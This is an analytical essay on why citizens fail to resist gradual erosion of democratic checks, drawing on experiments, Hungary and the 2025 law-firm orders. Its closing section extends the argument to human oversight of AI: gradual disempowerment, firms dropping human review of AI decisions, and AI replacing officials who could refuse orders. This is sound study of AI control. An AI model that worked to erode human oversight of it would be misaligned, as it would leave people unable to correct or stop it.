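The irregular governor's first act was the third most severe of the six, so he didn't start small. A leader may therefore gain more from holding back his worst act than from escalating steadily. But the six acts were fairly similar in severity. People had rated the mildest at 50 and the most severe at 68 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the rising and irregular orders may not have felt very different.

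The governor did badly when his acts came in falling order of severity, although Grillo and Prato's model might lead one to expect that people would be relieved to see milder acts follow. About half of the respondents voted to recall him after the first act. Of the 497 who did not, 164 voted for recall after the second. Yeung suggests that a severe first act put people on their guard. He also suggests that people add up the harm until it reaches a limit, which a governor reaches sooner if he starts with his worst acts.

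This isn't a direct test of Grillo and Prato's model, because Yeung's governor took nothing back and went on to commit new transgressions.

The experiment also leaves out the most obvious comparison, a governor who did all six things on the same day. Every transgressing governor took six separate steps, so Yeung's results show that the order of the steps matters, but not whether people would have resisted one large step more than six small ones.

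The respondents may also have found it unusually easy to turn against their own side. Earlier experiments mostly asked people to choose between an undemocratic candidate from their own party and a democratic one from the other. In one, by Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik, only a small fraction of Americans put democratic principles first. Yeung's respondents could remove the governor without handing his office to an opponent. The governor also offered no excuses, and the respondents had no history of loyalty to him.

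Respondents voted alone, paid nothing for voting and didn't learn what anyone else had decided. The experiment therefore measures whether people recognise transgressions and are willing to punish them, but not whether they can coordinate. The order of the steps made a large difference even though respondents had no coordination problem to solve, so at least part of the advantage of starting small must come from how individuals judge a leader. To measure what coordination adds, an experimenter could charge people for supporting a recall that fails and vary how much they know about other people's votes.

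### Watchdogs and jars of pennies

A better-known set of experiments did compare gradual with sudden change, but one of its two authors has since disowned it. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked volunteers to check other people's estimates of the money in a jar.

In each round, the watchdog saw a picture of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and an estimate of its value. To approve the estimate, she signed a statement that she honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then one of about $14. The other group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round to reach $14 in the eleventh round. From then on, both groups saw the same false estimates.

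In the basic version, a watchdog earned 4% of any estimate she approved. Each approval had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, with a $5 fine if the estimate was too far off. Approving a $14 estimate therefore paid 56 cents and carried an average fine of 50 cents. The table shows how often watchdogs approved the false estimates once both groups saw the same ones.

| Experiment | Participants | How watchdogs earned money | Approval after a gradual rise | Approval after a sudden jump |
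|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | By approving estimates | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | By approving estimates | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first half | 73 | By approving estimates | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | By judging estimates correctly | 19% | 3% |

In the second experiment, Gino and Bazerman also asked the watchdogs for their own estimates of the amount in the last four jars. Those who had seen the gradual rise estimated $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 for those who had seen the jump. The gradual rise seems to have partly misled people about how much the jars held, though they didn't believe the $14 figure.

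These results are now weak evidence. Many Co-Authors is a website where researchers who worked with Gino report on the data behind their joint papers. Bazerman wrote there in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the 2009 paper, and that the replication did not confirm the original results. He said he no longer stood by the paper's claims. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman did not have the raw data for any of them.

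Because the replication failed, nobody should cite the table as evidence that people notice gradual cheating less easily than sudden cheating, though the failure doesn't prove that they notice both equally easily. Even if the results had held up, they would have been about how well one person notices cheating and how willing that person is to object, since each watchdog could reject an estimate alone.

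Other experiments have looked at people's own misconduct, which is relevant to the officials who carry out a ruler's orders, and their results conflict. In four experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, David Welsh and colleagues found that minor misdeeds made it easier for people to justify more serious ones. But in the four experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, people were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when they could do so at once than when they had committed minor ones first, even though the payoffs were the same. So a ruler can't safely assume that asking an official for small favours first is the best way to get them to do something clearly wrong.

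### Which of Hungary's steps drew crowds

Hungary's government took many steps over many years, so we can at least compare those that drew street protests with those that did not. The table lists some of the main steps it took after Orbán's party, Fidesz, won its two-thirds majority in 2010.

| Date | Step | Public reaction | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Parliament limits the Constitutional Court's power to review budget and tax laws | No mass protest | The limit stayed |
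| 2011–12 | The government lowers judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 | No mass protest | Courts ruled against the change after many judges had gone |
| January 2012 | A new constitution takes effect | Tens of thousands protest in Budapest | The constitution stayed |
| October 2014 | The government proposes a tax on internet traffic | Tens of thousands protest | Orbán withdrew the tax within days |
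| April 2017 | Parliament passes a law aimed at the Central European University | Tens of thousands protest | The law stayed, and the university moved most of its teaching to Vienna |
| December 2018 | Parliament raises the limit on overtime and, on the same day, creates new administrative courts under strong ministerial influence | Weeks of protest, mainly about overtime | The overtime law stayed, but the government later dropped the courts |
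| 2025 | Parliament passes a law that police use to ban the Budapest Pride march | A crowd widely put at 100,000 or more marches anyway | The march went ahead |

The size of the protests had little to do with how much each step weakened the checks on the government. The internet tax did not weaken those checks, yet it provoked one of the few protests that made Orbán retreat quickly. The loss of experienced judges mattered far more to anyone who might later need a court to stop him, but it drew no comparable protest.

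Coordination theory offers one explanation. Everyone who used the internet could understand the tax, expected to pay it and knew that others would too. The Constitutional Court's powers over tax law were harder to follow, and few people could be sure that others cared about them. But the pattern of protests also fits a second explanation, that people simply cared more about their bills than about judges. In that case, knowing more clearly what others thought wouldn't have helped.

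The new constitution had a text and a starting date, so opponents could object to many changes at once. They turned out in large numbers, but the government kept the constitution. A visible step may help opponents gather without making them strong enough to win.

Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, explain why steps taken through a legislature can be hard to recognise as dangerous. Some are changes to procedures or party rules that look harmless. Others come in omnibus bills, which mix useful measures with damaging ones. The leader also claims that the real danger is immigration, communism or some other threat that calls for a stronger government. Riedl and colleagues argue that this uncertainty makes opposition alliances slower to form. The threat to democracy becomes easier to see once laws plainly suppress rights or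 shield the leader from oversight.

Hungary is a poor example of gradual change, though. Fidesz passed the new constitution less than a year after taking office, and by the end of 2011 it had also rewritten the election law. These large steps differed from a coup in that a parliament with the necessary majority approved them.

Governments like Orbán's find it hard to abolish elections because they base their claim to rule on winning them. Riedl and colleagues note that Hungary's opposition won Budapest in 2019, and that Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, had some success in the 2024 European elections. These elections gave opponents a fixed date and a public count of their strength, even after the national parliament had stopped restraining the government.

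### Why success rates mislead

A self-coup is an attempt by a leader already in office to seize power unlawfully, for example by closing the legislature. Comparing how often self-coups and gradual attempts succeed can be badly misleading, because leaders choose their method partly by how much resistance they expect. Even if most self-coups failed and most gradual attempts succeeded, that alone would not show that small steps are safer for the leader.

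According to Riedl and colleagues, a leader with a strong, disciplined party can change the law through the legislature, while a leader without one is more likely to call a referendum or bypass the other branches of government altogether. Leaders who try a sudden power grab may therefore fail more often because they were weaker to begin with.

The bias can also run the other way if the only leaders who dare to act suddenly are those sure of the army's support. Research on ordinary coups, in which someone else tries to remove the ruler, gives this idea some support. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* uses a statistical model that treats the decision to attempt a coup and its outcome as linked, and finds that plotters are more likely to try when they expect to succeed. Even so, about half of all coup attempts since 1946 failed to unseat the ruler, according to Timoneda, who studies the effects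 of failed coups on dictatorships. That figure covers only the attempts people thought worth making, so it doesn't show how a coup would fare at a randomly chosen moment.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are 100 strong leaders and 100 weak ones. A strong leader succeeds 80% of the time with small steps and 60% of the time with a sudden grab. A weak leader succeeds 30% of the time with small steps and 10% with a sudden grab. Small steps raise every leader's chance of success by 20 percentage points. The next table shows the success rates an outside observer would record.

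| Who chooses which method | Success rate of small steps | Success rate of sudden grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each group chooses each method | 55% | 35% |
| 90 strong leaders and 10 weak ones choose small steps | 75% | 15% |
| 10 strong leaders and 90 weak ones choose small steps | 35% | 55% |

Only the first row gives the true difference. The second makes small steps look three times as helpful as they are, and the third makes them look harmful. An observer who doesn't know how strong the leaders were can't tell which row describes the real world.

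Failed self-coups are also easier to notice than failed gradual attempts. A self-coup happens on a particular day, so historians record it even if it fails, as they will the attempts in Peru in 2022 and South Korea in 2024. A gradual attempt that fails early may leave only an abandoned bill, like Hungary's plan for administrative courts. Suppose ten leaders try to gain power gradually, six give up when their first steps meet resistance, and three of the other four succeed. Historians who count only the four who kept going will report a success rate of 75%, when the real rate is 30%.

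Researchers often choose cases by how they ended, which makes a success rate harder to estimate. Riedl and colleagues compare fifteen countries: five that had recovered at least partly, five where democracy had declined without giving way to authoritarian rule, and five that had become authoritarian. One-third recovered because the researchers chose the cases that way. Several countries in the middle group also soon recovered or got much worse, so the result of any count would depend on the year it stopped.

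Studying failures doesn't remove the problem either. In *Dodging the autocratic bullet*, Abels, Huttunen and colleagues (2024) examine "near misses", countries where democracy deteriorated but at least partly recovered within a few years. They conclude that erosion often begins gradually, when politicians break norms and face no immediate bad consequences. But they found their cases by searching for research that used the term "near misses", so the list reflects what scholars had already chosen to write about. It also mixes very different threats, including sudden ones such as Spain's in 1981, when some 200 armed civil guards interrupted parliament as it was choosing a prime minister.

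Some leaders don't appear in these records because, like the ruler in Weingast's equilibrium, they expected resistance and so didn't try to take more power. Yeung notes that successful recalls of governors may be rare for the same reason. A country with no attempted power grabs may have leaders who don't want more power, or leaders who want it but expect citizens to resist.

A fairer comparison would need something that changed a leader's pace without otherwise changing how much resistance he faced. Close election results could provide this. A party that barely wins the majority needed to change the constitution can move much faster than one that falls a seat short, although the two are about equally popular. With enough such pairs, researchers could compare how much resistance each kind of government met. But the larger majority also gives a party legal powers that the other lacks, so researchers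 would still have to separate the effect of those powers from the effect of speed.

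## Is failure to resist really a failure to coordinate?

Coordination theory assumes that people want to stop a ruler and hold back because they doubt that others will join them. But many people who don't resist may not want to. They may prefer the ruler to the alternative, see nothing wrong with what he did, or want him to face fewer checks. Others would like to stop him but are afraid, or would rather leave the work to someone else. Better information about what others think would help with only some of these obstacles.

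### Seeing the breach and voting for it

In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) measured how much Americans would give up to defend democratic rules. In 2018, 1,691 people each made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed at random in party, policies, age, profession and other traits. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as supporting fewer polling stations in areas that favoured the other party, or saying that the governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

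Taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's average share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%. But random matching creates many unusual candidates. The loss was only 3.5 percentage points among candidates whose combinations of party and policy were typical of real elections. Just 13.1% of respondents were willing to vote for the other party's candidate because their own party's candidate had taken such a position. Voters punished extramarital affairs and underpaid taxes more severely than attacks on democracy.

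Graham and Svolik explain this with a model in which voters weigh a breach against the policies they would lose by voting for the other candidate. For example, two candidates might stand at 0.2 and −0.2 on a single-issue scale where 0 is the centre. With Graham and Svolik's illustrative values, a voter at position *x* gains 6.4*x* from the policies of the candidate at 0.2, compared with his rival's, while a breach by that candidate lowers her payoff by 2. A voter at 0.2 gains only 1.28, so she deserts him even though she agrees with him exactly. A voter at 0.5 gains 3.2 and stays. The dividing point between voters who desert him and voters who stay is about 0.31. If the candidates move apart to 0.5 and −0.5, it drops to 0.125, and only voters very near the centre still punish the breach.

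The experimental results fit this. Graham and Svolik estimate that an undemocratic candidate would lose 12.9 points in an electorate whose voters saw little difference between the candidates' policies, and 3.0 points in one whose voters saw a large difference.

Doubt about other people can't easily explain these choices. The respondents answered alone and risked nothing. When they rated a list of political practices one to three weeks earlier, the vast majority recognised the ones in the experiment as undemocratic.

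A real election produced a similar result. The night before Montana's 2017 special election for the US House of Representatives, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those cast at the polls the next day. Only politically moderate precincts punished him by voting across party lines. Everyone could see what he had done, and a secret ballot protected anyone who wanted to vote against him.

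A coordination theorist can reply that a partisan voter is like the beneficiary in Weingast's game, who might help resist the abuse if she trusted the other side to do the same for her. Research led by Alia Braley offers some evidence for this. *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, a post about the research, attributes these voters' behaviour partly to a belief that their opponents will undermine democracy first. A voter who would hold her own party to the rules if she expected her opponents to do the same does have a coordination problem, but it comes from mistrust, and drawing the line more clearly would not solve it.

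Whether partisans punish their own side also depends on what they would lose by doing so. Most of Yeung's respondents eventually voted to recall a governor from their own party, in a vote that did not give his office to an opponent, so it is hard to argue that partisans don't care about breaches at all.

### Disagreeing about what counts as a breach

The voters in Graham and Svolik's study knew in the abstract which practices were undemocratic, but they may not have recognized one when their own candidate proposed it. Krishnarajan (2022) argues in *Rationalizing Democracy* that people often avoid choosing between party and principle by persuading themselves that their side has done nothing undemocratic.

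In late 2020, he had about 3,300 Americans read stories about an unnamed senator. In one story, the senator gave a dinner for a group that wanted less immigration, which broke no democratic rule. In another, the senator also promised the group a veto over immigration laws in return for campaign donations. Other respondents read the same stories about a group that wanted more immigration. After each story, respondents rated on a five-point scale whether the senator had made the country more or less democratic.

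People on average rated the undemocratic acts as worse than the ordinary ones, but their politics strongly affected their judgement. When a senator did something ordinary on behalf of the left, 48% of right-wing respondents thought it made the country "much less democratic", and 46% of left-wing respondents thought the same when he did something ordinary on behalf of the right. Right-wing respondents even rated undemocratic acts by their own side as at least as democratic as ordinary acts by the left. Krishnarajan repeated the main part of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies and found the same tendency, though it was weaker in old, well-functioning democracies.

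Some respondents may have used the democracy question to show support for their side. Krishnarajan tried to prevent this by first asking whether they approved of the senator's behaviour, so that they could vent before judging it. He also had them choose the principle they thought most important to democracy, such as free elections or civil liberties, and then asked how the senator's behaviour affected it. The bias persisted, so people who agree on a principle in advance can evidently still disagree about when somebody has broken it.

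Other disagreements are sincere and have little to do with party. Some people believe that whatever an elected majority decides is democratic, so they see nothing wrong with a government choosing judges by itself. In a 2021 experiment with Polish voters, the people most committed to independent courts and media were the harshest on candidates who rejected those principles, even after accounting for which party they supported. A signal from others would not have led the less committed voters to resist, because they had no hidden wish to do so.

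### When disagreement is a coordination problem

Weingast can reply to this evidence that disagreement over breaches is the problem his theory describes, and that a constitution or a pact is the remedy.

The reply works in some cases. Suppose A wants to forbid a president from dismissing any prosecutor, while B wants to forbid him only from dismissing prosecutors who are investigating him. The broad limit is worth 7 to A and 4 to B, and the narrow one is worth 5 to A and 6 to B, but neither is worth anything unless both defend it. Each would therefore rather defend the other's preferred limit than have none. Writing one of the two limits into a constitution can settle which one they defend without changing anybody's opinion of which is better.

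Now suppose B thinks the prosecutors are persecuting the president and wants him to be free to dismiss them. Either limit would leave her worse off than no limit, so she has no reason to defend whichever one is written into the constitution. Calling this a failure to coordinate only restates that A and B want different things.

Disagreement is therefore a coordination problem when both sides would rather defend the same limit together than do without it. We have to establish this from what people want, before we see whether they resist, or the argument is circular.

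The answer can change with people's prospects. A beneficiary prefers the abuse to a limit only while she feels safe from becoming the next victim. A voter who expects her party to lose the next election has good reason to want limits on whoever wins, but she may have none if she expects her party to govern for a generation. Weingast's reply is therefore more persuasive where power changes hands often than where one side expects permanent control.

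### Wanting fewer checks

People sometimes ask for the removal of limits that are supposed to protect them. Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2023), in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?*, tested whether they do so because a legislature is blocking reform.

In their model, a president proposes a reform that may help or harm the citizens. Under checks and balances, the reform passes only if the legislature agrees. Under special powers, the president decides alone but also takes something for himself. Let *q* be the chance that the reform is beneficial. Suppose that getting the right policy is worth 10 more to a citizen than getting the wrong one, and that the president would take 2. If the president always favours reform and the legislature always opposes it, the citizen can't learn from their positions whether the reform is beneficial. Granting special powers then changes her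 payoff by 10(2*q* − 1) − 2 on average. She should grant them at *q* = 0.8, where she gains 4, and refuse at *q* = 0.3, where she would lose 6.

Participants in the laboratory faced 14 such situations, mostly described in neutral terms, with "rule 1" and "rule 2" in place of checks and special powers. As expected, they granted special powers more often when the legislature blocked a reform likely to help them, but they also did so more often when it blocked one likely to harm them. They did so even when they knew that the legislature always judged reforms correctly and had opposed this one, so they were certain to lose money. Participants who misunderstood some situations don't seem to account for the result. The experimenters asked in every situation whether there was gridlock, which may have made people more impatient with it, though real presidents complain about gridlock far more insistently.

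Forteza and colleagues mention that Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, closed the legislature in 1992 and blamed it for blocking national reconstruction. In opinion polls, 71% of respondents supported the closure. Few breaches are easier to recognise than shutting down a legislature, so the case shows that a bright line may not help when most people approve of the ruler crossing it.

In the laboratory, people's consent to unchecked power had nothing to do with what they expected of the other participants, so a failure to coordinate doesn't explain why they consented. A coordination theorist could fairly reply that coordination matters later, because people may regret their consent and need one another to take the power back.

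### Fear and free riding

Fear of punishment often makes resistance a coordination problem, so it need not be a rival explanation for why people fail to resist. *Political salience and regime resilience* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, Huck and Humphreys, 2025) models citizens who each decide whether to attack or defend a regime. They like to act on their political values, but the winning side punishes those who opposed it.

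Suppose acting on her values is worth 2 to a woman who opposes the regime. If she joins a revolt and it fails, she loses 10 to the regime's punishment. If she defends the regime and the revolt succeeds, she loses 2 to the rebels' punishment. Under the model's formula, with equal weight on values and punishment, she joins only if the revolt has at least a two-in-three chance of success. If the regime raises its penalty to 30, she needs a chance of almost 88%. The threat deters her from joining by making her decision depend more on what others do, as coordination theory would predict.

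Fear is a separate explanation from failure to coordinate when a larger crowd would not make her safer. If she expects to lose 10 in the fighting even if the revolt succeeds, she should stay at home however many people join, and learning that millions agree with her would not change that.

A free rider also wants the ruler stopped, but the prospect of a large crowd may keep him at home. If people hear that a protest will be bigger than they thought, free riding is probably the greater obstacle if they become less likely to attend, and coordination probably is if they become more likely. Both effects can occur in the same group, so the overall change in turnout shows only which is stronger.

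### Blaming the people who object

Bystanders may also punish those who confront the ruler. If an opposition responds to court-packing with boycotts and street protests, some people will blame the opposition for the turmoil. Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, studies what happens when many people react this way. In such a game, people switch strategies over time, and strategies with above-average payoffs spread.

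Topaz's model has three strategies. Defenders protect democratic institutions, disruptors break those institutions' norms, and a non-punishing public tolerates disruptors but penalises the defenders who confront them. Defenders beat disruptors in a direct contest. The non-punishing public does better than defenders because it avoids the burden of defending institutions, and disruptors do better than the non-punishing public because it tolerates them.

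Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each encounter the strategy with the advantage gains 1 and the other loses 2. If 80% of people don't punish and the rest are evenly divided between disruptors and defenders, disruptors average 0.6 and defenders −1.5, so disruption spreads. Once disruptors make up 80%, defenders average 0.6 and start to recover. Once defenders make up 80%, people who don't punish have the advantage, and the cycle begins again. In another version of the model, the people who don't punish gain enough by accommodating disruptors that the two groups coexist permanently and defenders die out. In both versions, defenders would win if everyone else were a disruptor.

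The model depends on the assumption that the people who excuse norm-breaking are largely the same people who resent those who confront it. Nobody has tested this directly. Topaz reviews evidence that incivility on television lowers trust in politics and that violent or highly disruptive protests reduce support for a movement. He notes that this evidence does not show that peaceful protest, criticism or lawsuits are generally penalized. In small populations, the cycle stops once a strategy dies out, unless someone reintroduces it.

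A coordination theorist would see the bystanders' disapproval as one more burden on people who resist. If bystanders are unsure who started the conflict, a clear limit might reduce that burden by directing blame at the ruler. But bystanders who simply dislike conflict may become more hostile as resistance grows, in which case better coordination would make things worse for the people resisting.

### Telling the explanations apart

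Coordination theory would be impossible to refute if its supporters took every failure to resist as proof that people had failed to coordinate. It is also hard to refute because, when resistance and acquiescence are both equilibria, either outcome is consistent with it. The theory makes a testable prediction only about what happens when something changes people's expectations of one another.

A good test would use a public signal that adds no new fact about the ruler. Suppose everyone in a town already knows that the mayor has cancelled an election. Researchers send each person a message that repeats this fact, and tell half of them that everyone else has received the same message. That half should be more willing to resist if coordination is the obstacle, but not if they prefer the mayor to the alternative. The researchers would need many towns, because one town might stay quiet even if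 the theory were right.

A second test is to let people vote in secret, at no risk or burden to themselves, with an acceptable replacement on the ballot. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Why people don't resist | After a public signal with no new facts | In a secret, costless vote |
|---|---|---|
| They doubt that others will join | More resist | Against the ruler |
| They prefer the ruler's party or policies | No change | For the ruler |
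| They don't see a breach | No change | For the ruler |
| They want the checks removed | No change | For the ruler |
| They leave the work to others | Fewer resist, if they expect a bigger crowd | Against the ruler |
| They fear a danger that a crowd wouldn't reduce | No change | Against the ruler |
| They mind the confrontation more than the breach | No change, or fewer resist | For the ruler |

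Real signals rarely change only what people expect of others. People learn from a court ruling that others know about a breach, but they also learn that a judge thinks the act unlawful, which may change their own opinion. A signal can also make people care more. If the woman who needed a two-in-three chance of success placed twice as much value on acting on her beliefs, she would need only a one-in-two chance, even if her expectations of others stayed the same. An experimenter therefore has to give both groups equally vivid messages and vary only what they know about who else received them.

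Cason and Mui's laboratory games come fairly close to this test. Letting citizens write freely to each other made joint resistance far more common, even though their messages added no facts about the breach. This is good evidence that expectations matter, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because a victim who can write freely may also persuade a beneficiary to care.

### The law firms

In the spring of 2025, President Trump signed executive orders against several large American law firms. According to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the firms were associated with his political rivals. Some made deals with his administration, while four sued: Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. As the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* describes, the orders mainly sought to suspend the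 lawyers' security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and officials, and make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms.

The administration presented the orders as a response to misconduct. It accused Perkins Coie of commissioning a false dossier about Trump and Russia while working for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and of racial discrimination in hiring. It objected to WilmerHale's connection with Robert Mueller, who had led the investigation into Russian interference in that election. Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* reports that conservative groups later supported the administration in court, arguing that Perkins Coie had "unclean hands". The firms answered that the president was punishing them for their clients and opinions. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise and limited government, supported the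 firms. Its lawyer Morgan (2026) wrote that the orders singled them out because the president disliked their past cases and unpaid work.

Nine firms settled, promising a total of about $940 million in free legal work for causes that the administration supported. Paul Weiss, the only one already under an order, settled on 20 March 2025, and Trump withdrew the order. Skadden, Willkie Farr and Milbank followed within two weeks. Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman and Cadwalader settled on 11 April.

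All four firms that sued won in 2025, when four federal judges separately struck down the orders as unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Court Fight Against Law Firms Targeted in Orders*. Presidents of each party had appointed two of the judges. In March 2026 the Justice Department asked to drop its appeals, then changed its mind a day later.

At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer argued that courts may not review a president's decision to revoke a security clearance, even if someone lost it for refusing to pay a bribe, according to Law360. This is probably the government's strongest argument. Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* explains that courts have usually let presidents decide who sees classified material. The appeals court had apparently not ruled by 19 November 2026, when *Law Firm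 Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026) reported that the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, could imagine the case reaching the Supreme Court.

Paul Weiss's explanation for settling sounds at first like a coordination failure. Its chairman, Brad Karp, wrote to colleagues that the firm had prepared a lawsuit, but that even if it won, clients would still have thought it was out of favour with the government. He had hoped that other firms would support Paul Weiss. Instead, he wrote, some had tried to take its clients and lawyers.

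Suppose settling costs a firm 10 in free work and reputation. Resisting costs it 30 if its rivals settle, because nervous clients move to them, but only 5 if its rivals resist too. The firm should resist if it expects the others to, so this is a coordination problem. But if a firm that settles while the others resist also wins clients worth 8 from them, settling costs it only 2, and it does better to settle whatever the others do. A promise of solidarity from the rest of the profession would not change its decision. Poaching of the kind Karp described moves the situation towards this second case.

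The order of events also counts against a simple coordination explanation. By the end of March, judges had temporarily blocked much of the orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block and WilmerHale. On 4 April, more than 500 law firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, which publicly showed that much of the profession saw a transgression. Five of the largest firms still settled a week later. A coordination theorist could fairly reply that these five needed to be sure their main competitors would also refuse, and few of those competitors had signed.

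The four firms each went to court separately and won without help from the firms that had settled, whereas the ten people in the first example could succeed only if all of them resisted. A working court lets one determined victim enforce a limit, provided that the government obeys the ruling and the victim's clients don't leave in the meantime.

Self-interest better explains which firms settled. Several of the nine earn large sums from mergers and other deals that may need government approval, whereas Susman Godfrey specialises in trials and its clients pay it to fight. But WilmerHale and Perkins Coie also have big corporate practices and did not settle, and the partners' principles may have decided the matter at some firms. Both explanations probably contain some truth. A firm's client list determined how much it stood to lose, and the firm judged how likely that loss was partly by guessing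 what its rivals would do.

In April 2026 other law firms again supported the four, in a *Brief of Amici Curiae Law Firms in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees and Affirmance* (2026) by Eimer, Solberg and colleagues. The American Bar Association, the profession's main national body, has also sued, with Susman Godfrey representing it. Keckley (2026), in *Court Denies Gov't Bid To DQ Susman Godfrey In ABA's Suit*, reports that a judge refused in October to remove the firm from the case. When an association sues, individual firms don't have to come forward as plaintiffs, which should help if fear of standing out has kept them quiet.

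*White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals* (Knezevich, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge ordered the White House to hand over communications and records about the orders and the settlements. These may reveal what the administration threatened and what the firms asked for in return. But only the partners' own discussions could show whether a firm would have held out if it had been sure its rivals would too, and records of those discussions are more likely to be in the firms' files than in the government's.

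## Would the people who oversee AI systems have clear lines to act on?

Each law firm that sued could show a judge a signed order that named it. People who hand authority to AI systems may never have anything so definite to object to, such as a stolen election or a leader who stays past the end of a term. A company might let a system draft its emails, then send them, then sign small contracts. Delegated authority grows one permission at a time, and people usually grant each one willingly because it saves time or money.

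Coordination theory explains how people restrain rulers, so applying it to AI systems is an inference. Several writers on AI have described similar problems, but mostly by reasoning about incentives rather than testing what overseers do.

### Permissions that benefit whoever grants them

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden leap in AI or any plot by AI systems. People steer these institutions on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and also without trying, because economies and governments need their work. Shops sell what people want because people earn wages to spend there. If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken.

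Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop this, and answer "Not necessarily." Firms that keep close human oversight would lose business to firms that don't, and governments would face similar pressure from other governments. Companies that grew rich from AI could spend the money to influence laws and public opinion. The economy might also keep growing, which would hide the change. Labour's share of US national income has stayed around 60% for over a century. If it fell by one percentage point a year, no particular year would stand out as the time to act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes a gradual loss of control that no single agent or defining event causes.

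An overseer who grants a permission benefits even without a bribe, and other people bear some of the risk. But this doesn't necessarily mean that overseers face a coordination problem. Suppose two rival firms use AI to run their deliveries, and both employ people who can overrule it. Each firm earns 10 a year before paying 2 for this human review. A firm that drops review while its rival keeps it takes business worth 3 from the rival. For each firm that drops review, accidents and lost public trust also cost both firms 3 each. The table shows what one firm earns.

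| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 8 | 2 |
| Firm drops review | 10 | 4 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each firm gets 2 more by dropping human review, whatever its rival does, so both drop it and end up with 4 instead of 8. A clear definition of human review would not change either firm's choice.

If the firms expect to compete for many years, each can promise to keep human review for as long as the other does. A firm that secretly breaks the promise gains 2 a year until its rival finds out, then loses 4 in every later year. If each firm gives next year's earnings 0.8 of the weight of this year's, the agreement holds when discovery takes four years but fails when it takes five. Companies rarely publish how often a person checks their systems' decisions, so discovery could take a long time, though outside inspectors could speed it up.

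Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to work much less well unless most firms and countries adopt them. They add that the more money a limit costs people, the harder they will try to get around it. They therefore see these limits mostly as stopgaps.

### When refusal no longer stops anything

A ruler who can replace his officials with AI no longer has to worry about them refusing his orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a state that lives on oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens' taxes or goodwill.

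The ruler could replace his clerks gradually, before he gives them any unlawful order. Suppose a tax office has 100 clerks and can't function without the work of at least 60. AI takes over their jobs one at a time and obeys every order.

| Jobs done by AI | Clerks left | Refusals needed to stop the office | Share of remaining clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 41 | 41% |
| 30 | 70 | 41 | 59% |
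| 50 | 50 | 41 | 82% |
| 59 | 41 | 41 | 100% |
| 60 | 40 | Not possible | – |

At first, a minority of the clerks can stop the office by refusing to obey. Once AI does 59 of the jobs, every remaining clerk has to refuse, and each would need to be almost certain that all the others would refuse too. Replacing one more clerk removes their power to stop the office, even though that replacement looks the same as the previous one.

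In real offices, either no such exact number exists or nobody knows it. Kulveit and colleagues list identifying the points beyond which human influence becomes "critically compromised" as a research question. If people know only that such a point exists, they are tempted to leave resistance to others, like the neighbours who didn't know how much their flood wall would cost.

The example assumes that AI systems do whatever the government tells them. Systems trained to refuse unlawful orders might preserve some of the old check, but that check would then depend on the few people who train them.

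### The missing fire alarm

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that there will be no warning that everybody recognises, though overseers might hope to wait for one. Yudkowsky has long written about the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students answered a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Yudkowsky thinks each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, and saw only other people trying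 to look calm.

Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. Yudkowsky argues that people leave anyway because an alarm creates common knowledge, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

For AI, he writes, "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. After the program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, anyone could argue the same about Go. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later.

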